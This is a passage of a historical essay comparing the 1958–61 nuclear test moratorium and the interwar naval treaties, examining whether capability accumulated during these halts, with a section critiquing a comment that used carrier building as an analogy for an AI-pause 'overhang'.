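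Some of the experiments came close to being nuclear tests. Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* describes a series at Los Alamos in which bomb material either stayed short of a self-sustaining chain reaction or went very slightly past that point. Some released fission energy, but not a significant amount. The experiments checked whether a weapon was "one-point safe", meaning that accidentally setting off its conventional explosive at a single point would not cause a nuclear explosion.

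Some American weapons turned out to have one-point safety problems. Thorn and Westervelt report that the experiments showed the need for repairs, but that engineers could not make some of the design changes until full testing resumed at the end of 1961. The backlog of American work that built up during the moratorium therefore included fixes for known faults.

The pledge did not define a nuclear test, so scientists argued about which experiments it allowed. Before the halt began, Teller suggested a limit of at least 100 tons, arguing that nobody could detect explosions that small. Bradbury thought that any nuclear explosion, even in a safety experiment, would violate the spirit of the moratorium. In 1960, when officials were looking for a definition for a treaty, he proposed a limit of about ten pounds of TNT, while Brown preferred one to five tons.

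A weapon could also reach the military untested. In August 1958 Eisenhower ruled out further shots in the Pacific that year, which canceled a planned test of the W38, a 3,000-pound missile warhead. Livermore later took over the design. The warhead entered the stockpile in 1961–62 and left it in 1965, and according to Ogle nobody ever tested it.

### How the test organization ran down

To test a bomb, people have to design it, dig the tunnel or charter the ships, fire the device, and measure an explosion that lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Some of these skills held up better than others during the halt.

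Some groups found closely related work. Radiochemists, who judge a bomb's performance from its debris, had old samples to analyze and could practice on nuclear rocket engines under development in Nevada. Other teams joined Plowshare, a program to dig harbors and produce energy with nuclear explosions, or Vela, a program to detect other countries' tests. But Los Alamos was for some time in serious danger of losing its ability to measure how fast a bomb's chain reaction develops. The group that studied the inner workings of hydrogen bombs had very low morale by the end.

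The Pacific organization suffered most. About 60 military planners based at Los Alamos had worked out what each experimenter needed on the islands and arranged the transport and buildings. The government disbanded their task group in August 1959, which Ogle calls "possibly the most serious single move made during the moratorium" in the decline of atmospheric testing. The army went from about 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the main Pacific test site, at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later. The Secretary of Defense ordered all preparations for weapons tests to stop on January 1, 1960.

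Officials made these cuts partly to save money, but mainly because they expected any future American tests to take place underground or in outer space. By the spring of 1959 the Commission, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all held this view, because they thought public fear of fallout would rule out tests in the atmosphere. Planners estimated that a program of tests more than 100,000 kilometers from Earth would cost about 320 million dollars, while the site at Eniwetok decayed. Their forecast was wrong, and it shaped American readiness for the rest of the moratorium.

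Nevada was in better condition. Officially, the aim was to be able to test there within 90 days, but Washington kept withholding money for construction. In January 1961 Brown complained that the ability to resume full-scale underground tests quickly was essentially gone, and two months later he estimated that resuming them would take about six months. But workers had dug many tunnels by then, first for weapons tests and later for Vela's research on detecting underground explosions. Ogle concluded that by the end of 1960 the country was better able to test underground than it had been two years earlier.

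At a planning meeting in May 1961, EG&G, the contractor that timed and fired the tests, said it needed about four weeks to prepare for a test. Los Alamos had only ten of the detectors it used to measure the chain reaction, enough for two shots, and replacements could take up to 130 days. The Commission wanted the laboratories to be ready within three weeks to a month, but it would not allow any advance preparation at the Nevada site. That same month, Bradbury said that Los Alamos had no specific plans to resume testing immediately.

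### How quickly the United States responded

The United States exploded a small device under Nevada on September 15, 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet test. That was faster than any estimate from the spring.

The two weeks measure only how soon the country could explode any device at all, which is a modest standard of readiness. The Commission had only small underground tests ready. White House officials feared that these tests would look feeble next to the Soviet series, but Seaborg persuaded Kennedy that rushing into larger ones would be a mistake (Wellerstein).

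The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. It had to rebuild its task force and arrange to use Christmas Island in the Pacific. In his foreword, Foster calls the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly" for the people who carried it out.

Some specialists left during the moratorium. Shelton, an expert on the effects of nuclear explosions, resigned from the Defense Department and went to work for an aircraft company in Colorado (Shelton 1992, *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer*). After the Soviet tests, he returned as a contractor and spent nine months on the Pacific series. At least in his case, the skill survived outside the government and was available when the government wanted it again.

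Neglect may not explain most of the eight-month delay, because Kennedy was reluctant to resume atmospheric tests and put off the decision for political reasons. Ogle, who deplored the decline of Eniwetok, thought the United States would have used the site in 1961 and 1962 if it had still been in working order. But he doubted that this would have produced more information about weapons, and he wasn't sure the tests would have started any sooner.

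The delay also did less damage than people feared in 1961. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until nearly eight months after the Soviet Union did, but American reviewers later judged that the Soviet tests had brought no major military gain. In this case, the United States had enough time to respond even though its Pacific test organization had almost disappeared.

### Why the moratorium collapsed

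The Berlin crisis best explains the timing of the Soviet decision to resume testing, and Wellerstein calls it the real instigator. In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would upset the Western position in Berlin, and the Berlin Wall went up in August. He thought Kennedy was weak and wanted to look tough. The Soviet Union also had very few missiles that could reach the United States, while the United States had nuclear weapons close to Soviet borders.

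Khrushchev gave a different reason in his memoirs, claiming that the scientists and the military had pressed him to resume. Some evidence supports this. Only Sakharov objected at the Kremlin, and a Russian account from PRoAtom says Trutnev proposed the superbomb to impress foreigners who thought Soviet scientists were far behind. But Khrushchev had an obvious motive to spread the blame for breaking a popular moratorium, and his reply to Sakharov doesn't sound like that of a man whose advisers had pressured him into it.

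Moscow's public excuse was that the United States was about to begin testing underground. American records show that this claim was exaggerated but had some basis. During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy said he would order preparations for underground tests and consider resuming them promptly if talks failed. His opponent, Richard Nixon, promised to resume such tests if there was no progress by February 1961. In January 1961, the Commission's outgoing chairman told Congress that resuming would be the only prudent course if the Soviets kept prolonging the talks. By April, Livermore was asking for permission to prepare. But Kennedy had not decided to test, and in February he had asked what harm waiting until June would do.

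The French tests are a weaker explanation for the Soviet resumption. Khrushchev had promised to hold off only as long as Western countries did, so France's test in February 1960 gave him grounds to resume, but he waited another eighteen months. In Ogle's view, France's tests made an international agreement harder to reach, and they probably did no more than that.

The two sides deadlocked over inspection, so no treaty replaced the moratorium. They came fairly close in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, which a separate moratorium would cover. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of that separate moratorium. Their leaders might have done so at a summit, but it collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory on May 1. In later talks the Americans usually asked for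 20 inspections a year and the Soviets usually offered three. Khrushchev wrote afterward that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (Burr and Montford).

The deadlock had lasted for nearly three years by September 1961, so it can't explain why the halt ended that month. It does explain why Khrushchev could end the halt so easily, since he had no treaty to renounce, only his own promise to break. The long pause also made the return to testing a more frightening signal. But Berlin would have given him a reason to display nuclear strength even without a moratorium, so it is hard to attribute the burst of testing to the end of the halt alone.

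### Kennedy's conclusion and the 1963 treaty

In a televised address on March 2, 1962, about the return to atmospheric testing, Kennedy said the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected stopping again while keeping the laboratories on alert. He argued that the best scientists would not stay with an experiment that might never happen, and said the government had looked into the idea and found it unworkable.

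The decline of the Pacific organization supports his second point, though the quick restart in Nevada suggests that a country can preserve some readiness by giving its experts related work. His first point treats hidden explosions and secret preparations as one problem. The inspectors in the Geneva proposals would have looked for hidden explosions, but the Soviet Union prepared in secret and then exploded its bombs openly. Inspectors who arrived to examine a suspicious tremor would not necessarily have noticed a laboratory designing bombs or an air base getting ready to drop them.

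On August 5, 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They avoided the dispute over on-site inspection by leaving underground tests legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could have defeated the treaty in the Senate by opposing it. They supported it on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring of the Soviets, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

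The United States also adopted Safeguard C, which required it to stay ready to test in the places where the treaty banned testing. The resulting program, described in *The possibility of bigger bangs* (Wellerstein, 2021), was meant to let the country hold many atmospheric tests within 90 days if the Soviets broke the treaty as suddenly as they had ended the moratorium. Its planners hoped this readiness would deter the Soviets from breaking the treaty.

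Engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, built bomb casings with parachutes and fuzes already fitted, so that crews could insert a new device and drop it with little delay. One casing was the largest that would fit inside a B-52 bomber, and another was so big that it hung partly out of the aircraft. Crews practiced dropping the casings and rehearsed the measurements they would take, without a nuclear explosion.

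This readiness also faded. By the late 1970s the United States had given up the idea of testing a giant bomb, and Sandia gave NASA some of the equipment for moving the casings. Foster wrote in 1985 that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of the capability that a return to atmospheric testing would require. By then the treaty had lasted 22 years, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric testing.

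### Gaps in the archives

Much of this history depends on what people chose to write down afterward. Sakharov recalled wanting the 1961 test series to be so thorough that it would be the last in the atmosphere. According to PRoAtom's account, Soviet leaders and scientists also hoped the tests would advance disarmament talks. Both explanations may be sincere, but they are also what one would expect people to offer after the superbomb had become infamous and the 1963 treaty had made atmospheric tests disreputable. The participants also disagree about how the idea of a 100-megaton bomb came up at the Kremlin.

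The American record also has gaps. Before Ogle's book was released, censors removed passages, including some on how quickly the government wanted to be able to resume testing. Ogle planned a final chapter on lessons learned but died without leaving an outline, so his editors wrote an epilogue instead. In his foreword, Foster treats the story as a warning against being unprepared. Politicians were debating that issue in 1985, when the Soviet Union was proposing another moratorium and the Reagan administration had just refused it.

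The most useful missing document would be a dated Soviet order to prepare the test sites. If the order came in 1960 or early 1961, Soviet plans to resume testing predated the peak of the Berlin crisis. If it came in July 1961, Soviet crews reached nearly a test a day less than two months later, so they must have stayed very ready to test throughout the moratorium.

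## Warship building before and after the naval treaties lapsed

The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s are easier to follow than the test moratorium because treaties set them out with exact terms and an end date. The ships are also easier to date than bomb designs, since work on a warship officially starts when builders lay its keel, the spine of the hull, and navies recorded that day for nearly every large ship of the period.

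### What the treaties limited

In 1921 the United States and Japan were both building large new fleets. Britain would once have outbuilt them, but the First World War had left it nearly bankrupt, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article by the pseudonymous naval writer Bean. On February 6, 1922, at a conference in Washington, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped all five fleets.

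The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets separate caps for aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and similar vessels). The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns wider than 8 inches.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
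|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. The usual maximum for a carrier was 27,000 tons. Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, but a country could build as many of them as it liked.

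The treaty also stopped nearly all battleship building until November 1931, though Britain could build two and France and Italy could build a few. The United States gave up 13 unfinished capital ships and Japan gave up six, but each country turned two of the hulls into carriers. The treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice.

The London treaty of April 1930 extended the halt. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred the parties from laying down replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to retire nine older battleships between them and accepted caps on smaller ships, including limits of 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.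 Under one clause, the right to replace an old ship was "not lost by delay," so the treaty explicitly allowed a backlog of battleships to build up.

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Hull (1934) confirmed this the same day in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratios that kept its fleet smaller than the American and British fleets. He also denied any intention "to proceed to naval aggrandisement", though Japanese designers were secretly working on battleships far above the treaty's size limit. Japan's rivals had two years to prepare for the end of the caps, whereas the Soviet Union gave two days' notice before resuming nuclear tests in 1961.

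Talks on a new treaty opened in London in December 1935, and the Japanese delegates walked out on January 15, 1936. American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they could win an arms race. The Los Angeles Times wrote "So now for a naval race!" in a cheerful editorial quoted by the US Naval Institute.

The United States, Britain and France signed a much weaker treaty that March. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship but dropped every cap on total tonnage. The signatories promised to tell each other about each ship at least four months before laying its keel, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. They could suspend the treaty in wartime, and could build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did so first. They used the second clause in June 1938, raising the battleship limit to 45,000 tons after Japan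 refused to disclose its plans.

### Battleships and carriers begun each year

The table gives the number of battleships (B) and fleet carriers (C) that each country began building. Battlecruisers, which were faster and usually less heavily armored, count as battleships. The table omits carriers under 10,000 tons, ships converted from other types and a British repair carrier. For France, Italy and Germany it covers only battleships, because none of them finished a carrier begun in these years.

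| Year | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy | Germany | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10 B | 0 | 4 B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Before the limits |
| 1921 | 3 B | 0 | 2 B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Before the limits |
| 1922 | 0 | 2 B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Limits in place |
| 1923–30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Limits in place |
| 1931 | 1 C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Limits in place |
| 1932 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 B | 0 | 0 | Limits in place |
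| 1933 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Limits in place |
| 1934 | 2 C | 0 | 1 C | 1 B | 2 B | 0 | Limits in place |
| 1935 | 0 | 1 C | 0 | 1 B | 0 | 2 B | Limits in place |
| 1936 | 1 C | 0 | 1 C | 1 B | 0 | 2 B | Last year of the limits |
| 1937 | 1 B | 5 B, 4 C | 1 B, 1 C | 0 | 0 | 0 | First year after expiry; war in China from July |
| 1938 | 1 B | 0 | 1 B, 1 C | 0 | 2 B | 0 | US building law in May |
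| 1939 | 3 B, 1 C | 2 B, 2 C | 0 | 1 B | 0 | 2 B | War in Europe from September |
| 1940 | 3 B | 0 | 2 B | 0 | 0 | 0 | US building law in July |
| 1941 | 2 B, 5 C | 1 B | 1 C | 0 | 0 | 0 | US and Japan at war from December |

### Whether building sped up

In 1937 the United States, Britain and Japan together began building seven battleships and five carriers. These were their first battleships since 1922, but for the most part the three countries did not build battleships faster than they had before the treaty limits. The United States began 13 in 1920 and 1921 but only five from 1937 through 1939. Japan began six in the earlier period and two in the later one.

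Those two years may be too high a baseline, because they were the height of an arms race and American yards were catching up on work the war had delayed. From 1910 through 1919, the United States began 16 battleships, or 1.6 a year. From 1937 through 1939, it began 1.7 a year. American battleship building returned to about its old pace when the halt ended, and rose clearly above it only in 1940 and 1941, when the country began five battleships.

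Britain began five battleships in 1937, a sharp jump, though it had built them about that fast in the last years before 1914. It began none in 1938 and two in 1939. Its carriers are the best example of a burst, because it began four in 1937 after only one fleet carrier in the previous eighteen years.

The Americans, by contrast, began no carriers in 1937 or 1938. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) says that the American and British navies were both slow to add carriers even after Japan left the treaty system. That fits the American record better than the British one.

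### Whether anyone caught up

The Washington treaty's replacement tables are a good basis for estimating how many battleships the 1930 extension prevented. The tables, in the official text from the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), list when each country could begin each new battleship once the first halt ended. The United States and Britain could each begin 15 between 1931 and 1939, and Japan could begin nine, one a year. The 1930 London treaty canceled the first six years of this schedule.

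| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled for 1931–36, none begun | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Scheduled for 1937–39 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Begun in 1937–39 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Begun in 1940–41 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total begun by end of 1941 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 4 of 9 |
| Eventually finished as battleships | 10 | 6 | 2 |

From 1937 through 1939, the United States began as many battleships as the old schedule had set for those years, so it made up none of the ten it had missed. Britain began two of the ships it had missed but finished neither. Japan fell one further behind. By the end of 1941, none of the three had yet caught up.

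Japan came closer to its schedule in tonnage than in number of ships. Its new battleships displaced about 64,000 tons each, so the four it began came to about 80 percent of the scheduled tonnage. But it finished only two as battleships, and those came to about 40 percent. The ten American ships came to roughly 400,000 tons, about three-quarters of the 525,000 scheduled.

The schedule indicates what would have happened under the Washington treaty alone, but not what would have happened with no treaty. At its 1910–19 rate, the United States would have begun 32 battleships from 1922 through 1941 instead of ten. Bean doubts that it would have built anything like that many. In Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), he argues that the American and British governments would not have tolerated another naval race, and that fleets would probably not have been much larger without the treaties.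 He adds that the caps may even have helped the navies, because admirals could point to them as a target when governments were cutting budgets. If he is right, the navies had much less lost building to make up. But the United States and Japan gave up 19 unfinished capital ships in 1922, which suggests that the first treaty, at least, prevented a good deal of building.

### Expiry, threat and war

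Britain laid the keels of two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day after the halt ended. The timing is strong evidence that the treaty had been holding Britain back. The British government had asked for a longer halt, against its admirals' advice. If the other powers had agreed, Britain would presumably not have begun those ships that day.

The London treaty halted new battleships only through 1936, so the halt would have ended then even if Japan had stayed in the Washington treaty. The old building schedule would have resumed, and countries could have added the ships they had postponed. All the battleships that the United States, Britain and Japan began from 1937 through 1939 would have fitted within that allowance by number, although Japan's were far too large. Japan's withdrawal therefore can't explain why battleship building resumed in 1937, but it helps explain the size of the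 ships and the number of carriers. The two carriers Japan began in 1937 and 1938 would alone have used up more than 60 percent of its old carrier allowance.

In continental Europe, the rush began before the limits ended. France, Italy and Germany began ten battleships between 1932 and the end of 1936, but only five in the next three years. Italy's two ships of 1934 nominally fell within the exception in the London treaty. France's third new battleship, begun in 1935, took it past the 70,000 tons that its own exception allowed. Germany had never signed the Washington or London treaties, but the peace settlement of 1919 barred it from building such ships. It began one in May 1935, before Britain agreed to let it build a fleet 35 percent as large as Britain's. Naval Gazing concludes that by 1935 the halt could not have continued, because other countries needed an answer to these fast new ships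 and their own battleships were nearly 20 years old.

The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because neither treaty covered it. It was free to begin battleships throughout the 1920s and early 1930s, though it had little industry to build them with. It began its first two in 1938, at about the same time as everyone else. The end of the treaties can't have caused this, so the growing danger of war and the growth of Soviet industry are better explanations.

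The American building laws also followed events abroad more closely than they followed the treaties. The first big law passed in 1934, while both treaties were in force. According to the US Naval Institute, Congress approved more than 100 ships and 1,000 aircraft over eight years. The navy was still below its treaty limits, so most of these ships were legal. Roosevelt also had an economic motive, since governments had by then come to see warship spending as a way to revive their economies.

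In May 1938, with Japan at war in China, Congress raised the authorized size of the fleet by about a fifth. Somogyi and Blanton say Congress authorized a new carrier, Hornet, that year because other countries had already built beyond the treaty limits. In July 1940, a month after France surrendered to Germany, Congress approved a further increase of about 70 percent. Construction was slow to start after these laws passed. The Americans began building Hornet in September 1939 and Essex, the first carrier of the next class, in April 1941.

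Because the war began at different times for different countries, no single date separates the burst of 1937–39 from wartime building.

- Britain began seven battleships and five carriers between the end of the limits and September 1939, when it went to war. After that it began one of each by the end of 1941, and it stopped work on two of the seven battleships.
- The United States began five battleships and one carrier from 1937 through 1939, then five battleships and five carriers in 1940 and 1941. It laid all these keels before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but most of them after the fall of France.
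- Japan was already fighting in China when it laid its first keel after the treaties, in November 1937. It had been planning these ships for years, however, so that war can't be the only reason for them.

In a comment under his 2018 article, Bean points out that no country laid down a proper battleship after entering a war and finished it in time to fight. This holds for Japan only if its war in China doesn't count. With that possible exception, the battleships that fought in the Second World War all came from peacetime programs. Most of the ships the United States built after 1941 were types that took less time to build, such as small carriers, destroyers and landing ships.

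### How the case entered the AI debate

In a 2023 online discussion of the AI Impacts essay on overhangs, one reader offered the naval treaties as a historical example. He argued that American carrier strength grew about eightfold after the limits ended. Aircraft had kept improving during the treaty years while navies built few ships, he said, so better aircraft and new ships arrived together once building resumed. He expected a similar jump after an AI pause, though not enough to catch up fully.

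His eightfold figure starts with seven American fleet carriers and one escort carrier, a small, slow type that he counted as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, for a total of 7.3. The United States then built 141 carriers during the war. He counted 27 of these as fleet carriers and the other 114 as 0.3 each, for a total of 61.2, which is 8.4 times the starting total.

The division is correct, but it compares the ships built during the war with the ships that existed before it. To measure growth, he should have added the original 7.3 and subtracted the carriers lost in the war (four fleet carriers and seven smaller ones). That gives 62.4, or 8.5 times the starting figure, so the mistake makes little difference.

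The ship counts matter more. The 27 fleet carriers seem to include nine light carriers, which had cruiser hulls and carried about a third as many aircraft as an Essex. About 38 of the escort carriers went to the British navy. American carrier strength grew about sixfold if each light carrier counts as 0.3 of a fleet carrier and the British ships are excluded.

The biggest problem is that the commenter starts from the seven fleet carriers the United States had in December 1941, five years after the treaties lapsed. At the end of 1936, it had six in service or under construction. Over the next five years of peace, it finished those under construction and added only Hornet and one escort carrier. On the commenter's scale, strength rose 22 percent in that period, from 6 to 7.3, and nearly all of the growth he described came after Pearl Harbor.

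Jeffrey Heninger, who did the research for the AI Impacts essay, looked into the suggestion and found a dataset of the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. It seemed to show an overhang between the wars for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. But Bean then convinced him that the data were unreliable. The series mixed warships with support ships, and ships in active service with ships in reserve. It gave wrong dates for well-known events, such as the first nuclear submarine entering service, and some figures seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

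The commenter replied that the carrier count was enough without the dataset, though he had quoted its figures for the United States, 1.96 million tons in 1940 and 11.27 million in 1945. The treaty caps suggest that Bean's criticism was fair. Together, the caps allowed the United States about 1.19 million tons of warships at the end of 1936, and no new American battleships had entered service by the end of 1940. Much of the dataset's 1940 figure must therefore be support ships and old vessels outside the caps.

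Bean also disputed the commenter's explanation, arguing that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war and would have built many ships in any war with Japan. He believed that with neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945. He also thought the commenter overrated carriers as a measure of naval power, since carrier aircraft sank only two battleships at sea and needed many planes each time.

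Bean is right about the cause. Before 1937 the treaty allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers, and the navy used nearly all of it, so carrier building was limited but not halted. If the limits had been holding back stored-up capability, some new carriers should have been started in 1937 or 1938, but the United States began none in those years. The commenter's point about aircraft is stronger, because carriers did become much more useful as aircraft improved. But no treaty limited aircraft, and those improvements would have reached the fleet with or without a cap on ships.

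### What tonnage can show

An accurate tonnage series can show whether a navy grew or shrank over decades and roughly by how much. It is much worse at showing what happened in the few years after a limit ended, because it counts ships only once they are finished. The United States began the carriers Yorktown and Enterprise in 1934, under the treaties, but they joined the fleet in 1937 and 1938, so a tonnage series would show them as growth after the limits ended. Britain and the United States began new battleships in 1937, but the first entered service in December 1940 and April 1941 respectively, when wartime building was already adding to the totals. Counting ships by the date their keels were laid avoids this problem, but it includes ships that were never finished.

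Navies also sometimes understated their official tonnage. Italy's battleships of 1934 were supposed to displace 35,000 tons but displaced about 40,000. Bean estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent before the cheating became obvious. Even accurate figures from before and after 1922 are not directly comparable, because the treaty measured new ships without their fuel and let existing ships keep their old national ratings.

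Tonnage is also a poor measure of fighting power. A new 35,000-ton battleship was several knots faster than the old ships it replaced, and a carrier's value depended heavily on its aircraft. A fleet could therefore improve greatly while its tonnage stayed the same, as the American fleet did when the navy modernized its old battleships under the treaties.

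## Designs, shipyards and money in the treaty years

A country needed three things to begin a battleship in 1937: a design, a berth big enough for the hull, and firms that could make heavy guns and armor. If capability built up unused under the treaties, these inputs should have improved while the limits were in force. Some did, but British arms makers lost most of their capacity in those years, and equipment shortages were still delaying British warships in 1939.

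### What improved during the halt

The treaties stopped battleship building, but yards went on building cruisers, destroyers, submarines and merchant ships, so engineers could still improve engines, steel and welding. Aircraft, which no treaty limited, improved quickly too. Navies used most of these advances as they came, in new cruisers and on existing carriers, so the fleet as a whole had no large backlog of unused advances in 1937. But a designer who started a battleship in the mid-1930s could draw on more than ten years of progress that hardly any battleship had yet used.

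The limits also pushed designers toward different ships. The Washington treaty barred the United States from strengthening its island bases in the western Pacific, so American planners needed a fleet that could cross the ocean without them. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the navy's senior officer, asked for modernized battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and 10,000-ton cruisers. By the mid-1930s the navy was counting on new carriers and submarines with twice the range of earlier ones. The US Naval Institute credits tight treaty limits and budgets with making American admirals more inventive. If that is right, the treaties helped cause these improvements, because a navy with good bases and no tonnage caps would have had less reason to look for them.

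### Japan's secret preparations

The design of Japan's battleships Yamato and Musashi is the best example of one that was ready when the limits ended. According to Navypedia, Japanese designers prepared 24 versions in 1934 and 1935, while the Washington treaty still limited battleships to 35,000 tons. The versions ranged from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, with speeds of 24 to 31 knots and guns of about 16 or 18 inches. The designers assumed that the locks of the Panama Canal would limit the size of American battleships. By October 1935 they had settled on nine 18-inch guns and 27 knots. According to Trench Art's *Japan's Super Battleships Were Awesome—And a Waste*, the navy rejected a well-armored 31-knot version as too large.

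This design work broke no rule because the treaties limited only ships, but the navy hid it anyway. It officially called the 46-centimeter guns 40-centimeter weapons, and according to NavWeaps, their real size was a closely guarded secret until after the war.

All this preparation gave Japan a much bigger ship, but it didn't let Japan start building early. The designers had planned to combine diesel engines with steam turbines. The navy was having trouble with its large diesels, and replacing a faulty one inside a battleship would have been very difficult, so the designers switched to steam alone and finished the design only in March 1937. The builders also had to widen and lengthen their facilities and dredge the approaches before they could begin Yamato, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). They laid the keel in November, ten months after Britain began its first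 two battleships of the year.

The dates also suggest that the design was preparation for leaving the Washington treaty, rather than work that had accumulated during the halt. Japan began it in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave.

Japanese yards had stayed in practice by building the ships that the treaties allowed. A U.S. Naval Institute (1951) article describes a "steady procession" of Japanese cruisers, destroyers, carriers and submarines between the wars. *Peacetime Naval Rearmament, 1933–39* (McGrath, 2019) dates the revival of American shipbuilding to 1933, more than three years before the limits ended, so the 1951 article is unfair to the American yards of the mid-1930s when it describes American yards as idle.

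Japan also built a few naval support ships that yards could later convert into aircraft carriers. These ships clearly made Japan readier to expand its carrier fleet, but no rush of carriers followed in 1937. Two of them, begun in 1934 and 1935, became the small carriers Zuiho and Shoho, and the first was not ready until the end of 1940.

Historians can't check much of this against Japanese files because, at the end of the war, Japan destroyed many of its records of designing and building the two battleships. American investigators had to guess at the missing details. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Yamato* (2023) reports that later accounts relied heavily on a Japanese naval designer's 1953 article. Designers may have begun sketching such ships before 1934 without any record surviving.

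### The canceled designs and the ships that came later

Fifteen years before Yamato, Britain and Japan had both planned battleships of nearly 50,000 tons. Britain ordered its G3 battlecruisers in 1921 and canceled them because of the Washington treaty. Japan's No. 13 class never got past the design stage. The table compares the figures usually given for those designs with those for the first battleships the two countries began in 1937.

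| Ship | Status | Displacement (tons) | Main guns | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3 (Britain) | Canceled in 1922 | about 48,000 | nine 16-inch | about 32 |
| King George V (Britain) | Begun in 1937 | about 37,000 | ten 14-inch | 28 |
| No. 13 class (Japan) | Dropped after the 1922 treaty | about 47,500 | eight 18-inch | 30 |
| Yamato (Japan) | Begun in 1937 | about 64,000 | nine 18-inch | 27 |

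King George V was about a quarter lighter and four knots slower than the G3, and it carried smaller guns. But it is a poor test of what Britain could have built, because the 1936 treaty still limited British battleships to 35,000 tons. Britain had also chosen 14-inch guns, hoping other countries would accept them as the new maximum. By the time Japan refused, changing to a bigger gun would have meant a long delay.

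Yamato is a better test because no treaty restrained it. It was about a third heavier than the ship Japan had planned in 1921, and much of the extra weight was armor. Its firepower was roughly the same, with one more gun of the same size, and it was three knots slower.

The United States later built a battleship close to the G3 that Britain had designed in 1921. Iowa, begun in 1940 under the relaxed limit of 45,000 tons, carried nine 16-inch guns at about 33 knots. It also had radar and many more anti-aircraft guns, which the table leaves out, and the G3 might not have met its planned figures if Britain had finished it.

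Battleships had grown much faster before the treaty. The British Dreadnought of 1906 displaced about 18,000 tons and had 12-inch guns. By 1921, designs had gained some 30,000 tons and four inches of bore. Another fifteen years at that pace would have produced ships of nearly 80,000 tons with 20-inch guns, though docks, canals and budgets would probably have stopped the growth well before then. No ship begun after the halt reached that size. Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union all began battleships larger than those planned in 1921, but only Japan finished any.

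Even Japan's effort may have been a mistake. The US Naval Institute argues that Japan spent too much on the Yamato class and neglected intelligence and antisubmarine warfare, which might have saved its fleets.

### How British arms makers lost capacity

The Washington treaty quickly reduced British arms makers' orders. British yards had naval orders worth nearly £12 million before the talks, and £721,000 six months after the signing. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, found that the companies' directors had expected less business after the war but had not seriously considered that orders might almost stop.

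In 1933 government planners reviewed twelve companies that had made arms in 1914. Three had gone out of business, and Vickers had absorbed a fourth. Most of the others had few arms orders or none. Only Vickers could still take large orders of every kind. The merged company, Vickers-Armstrong, was the only remaining British maker of turret mountings, the heavy machinery that carries and turns a battleship's guns.

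The figures for armor plate are the most complete. They come from *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter in the official history of British war production.

| Date | Tons of armor a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1918 | 60,000 | Most that five firms could make (they were making 44,000) |
| After the Washington treaty | 3,500 | Capacity of the three firms that remained |
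| 1936 | 22,000 | Estimated need |
| 1939 | 42,000 | Estimated need |
| Mid-1938 | 62,000 | Output that existing plant could reach in wartime |

British armor capacity fell by 94 percent in the treaty years, whereas the inputs in the invented example of a three-year halt kept improving. Unlike the makers of AI chips, armor makers relied almost entirely on one kind of customer, navies, so they had little reason to keep their plants when the orders stopped.

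The government saw the danger and paid to reduce it. Hansard, the official report of Parliament, records a member pointing out that one of the country's five armor plants could supply all the cruisers Britain was allowed to build until 1931 (*HC Deb 09 November 1926*, 1926). When he asked whether the Admiralty was keeping the others open for when Britain built heavy ships again, the minister said it was. The Admiralty did this by sharing orders among all the makers at prices that covered the high cost of small batches (Hansard, November 17, 1926). In the year to March 1929, it also paid armor makers £89,997 just to maintain capacity (Hansard, November 15, 1929).

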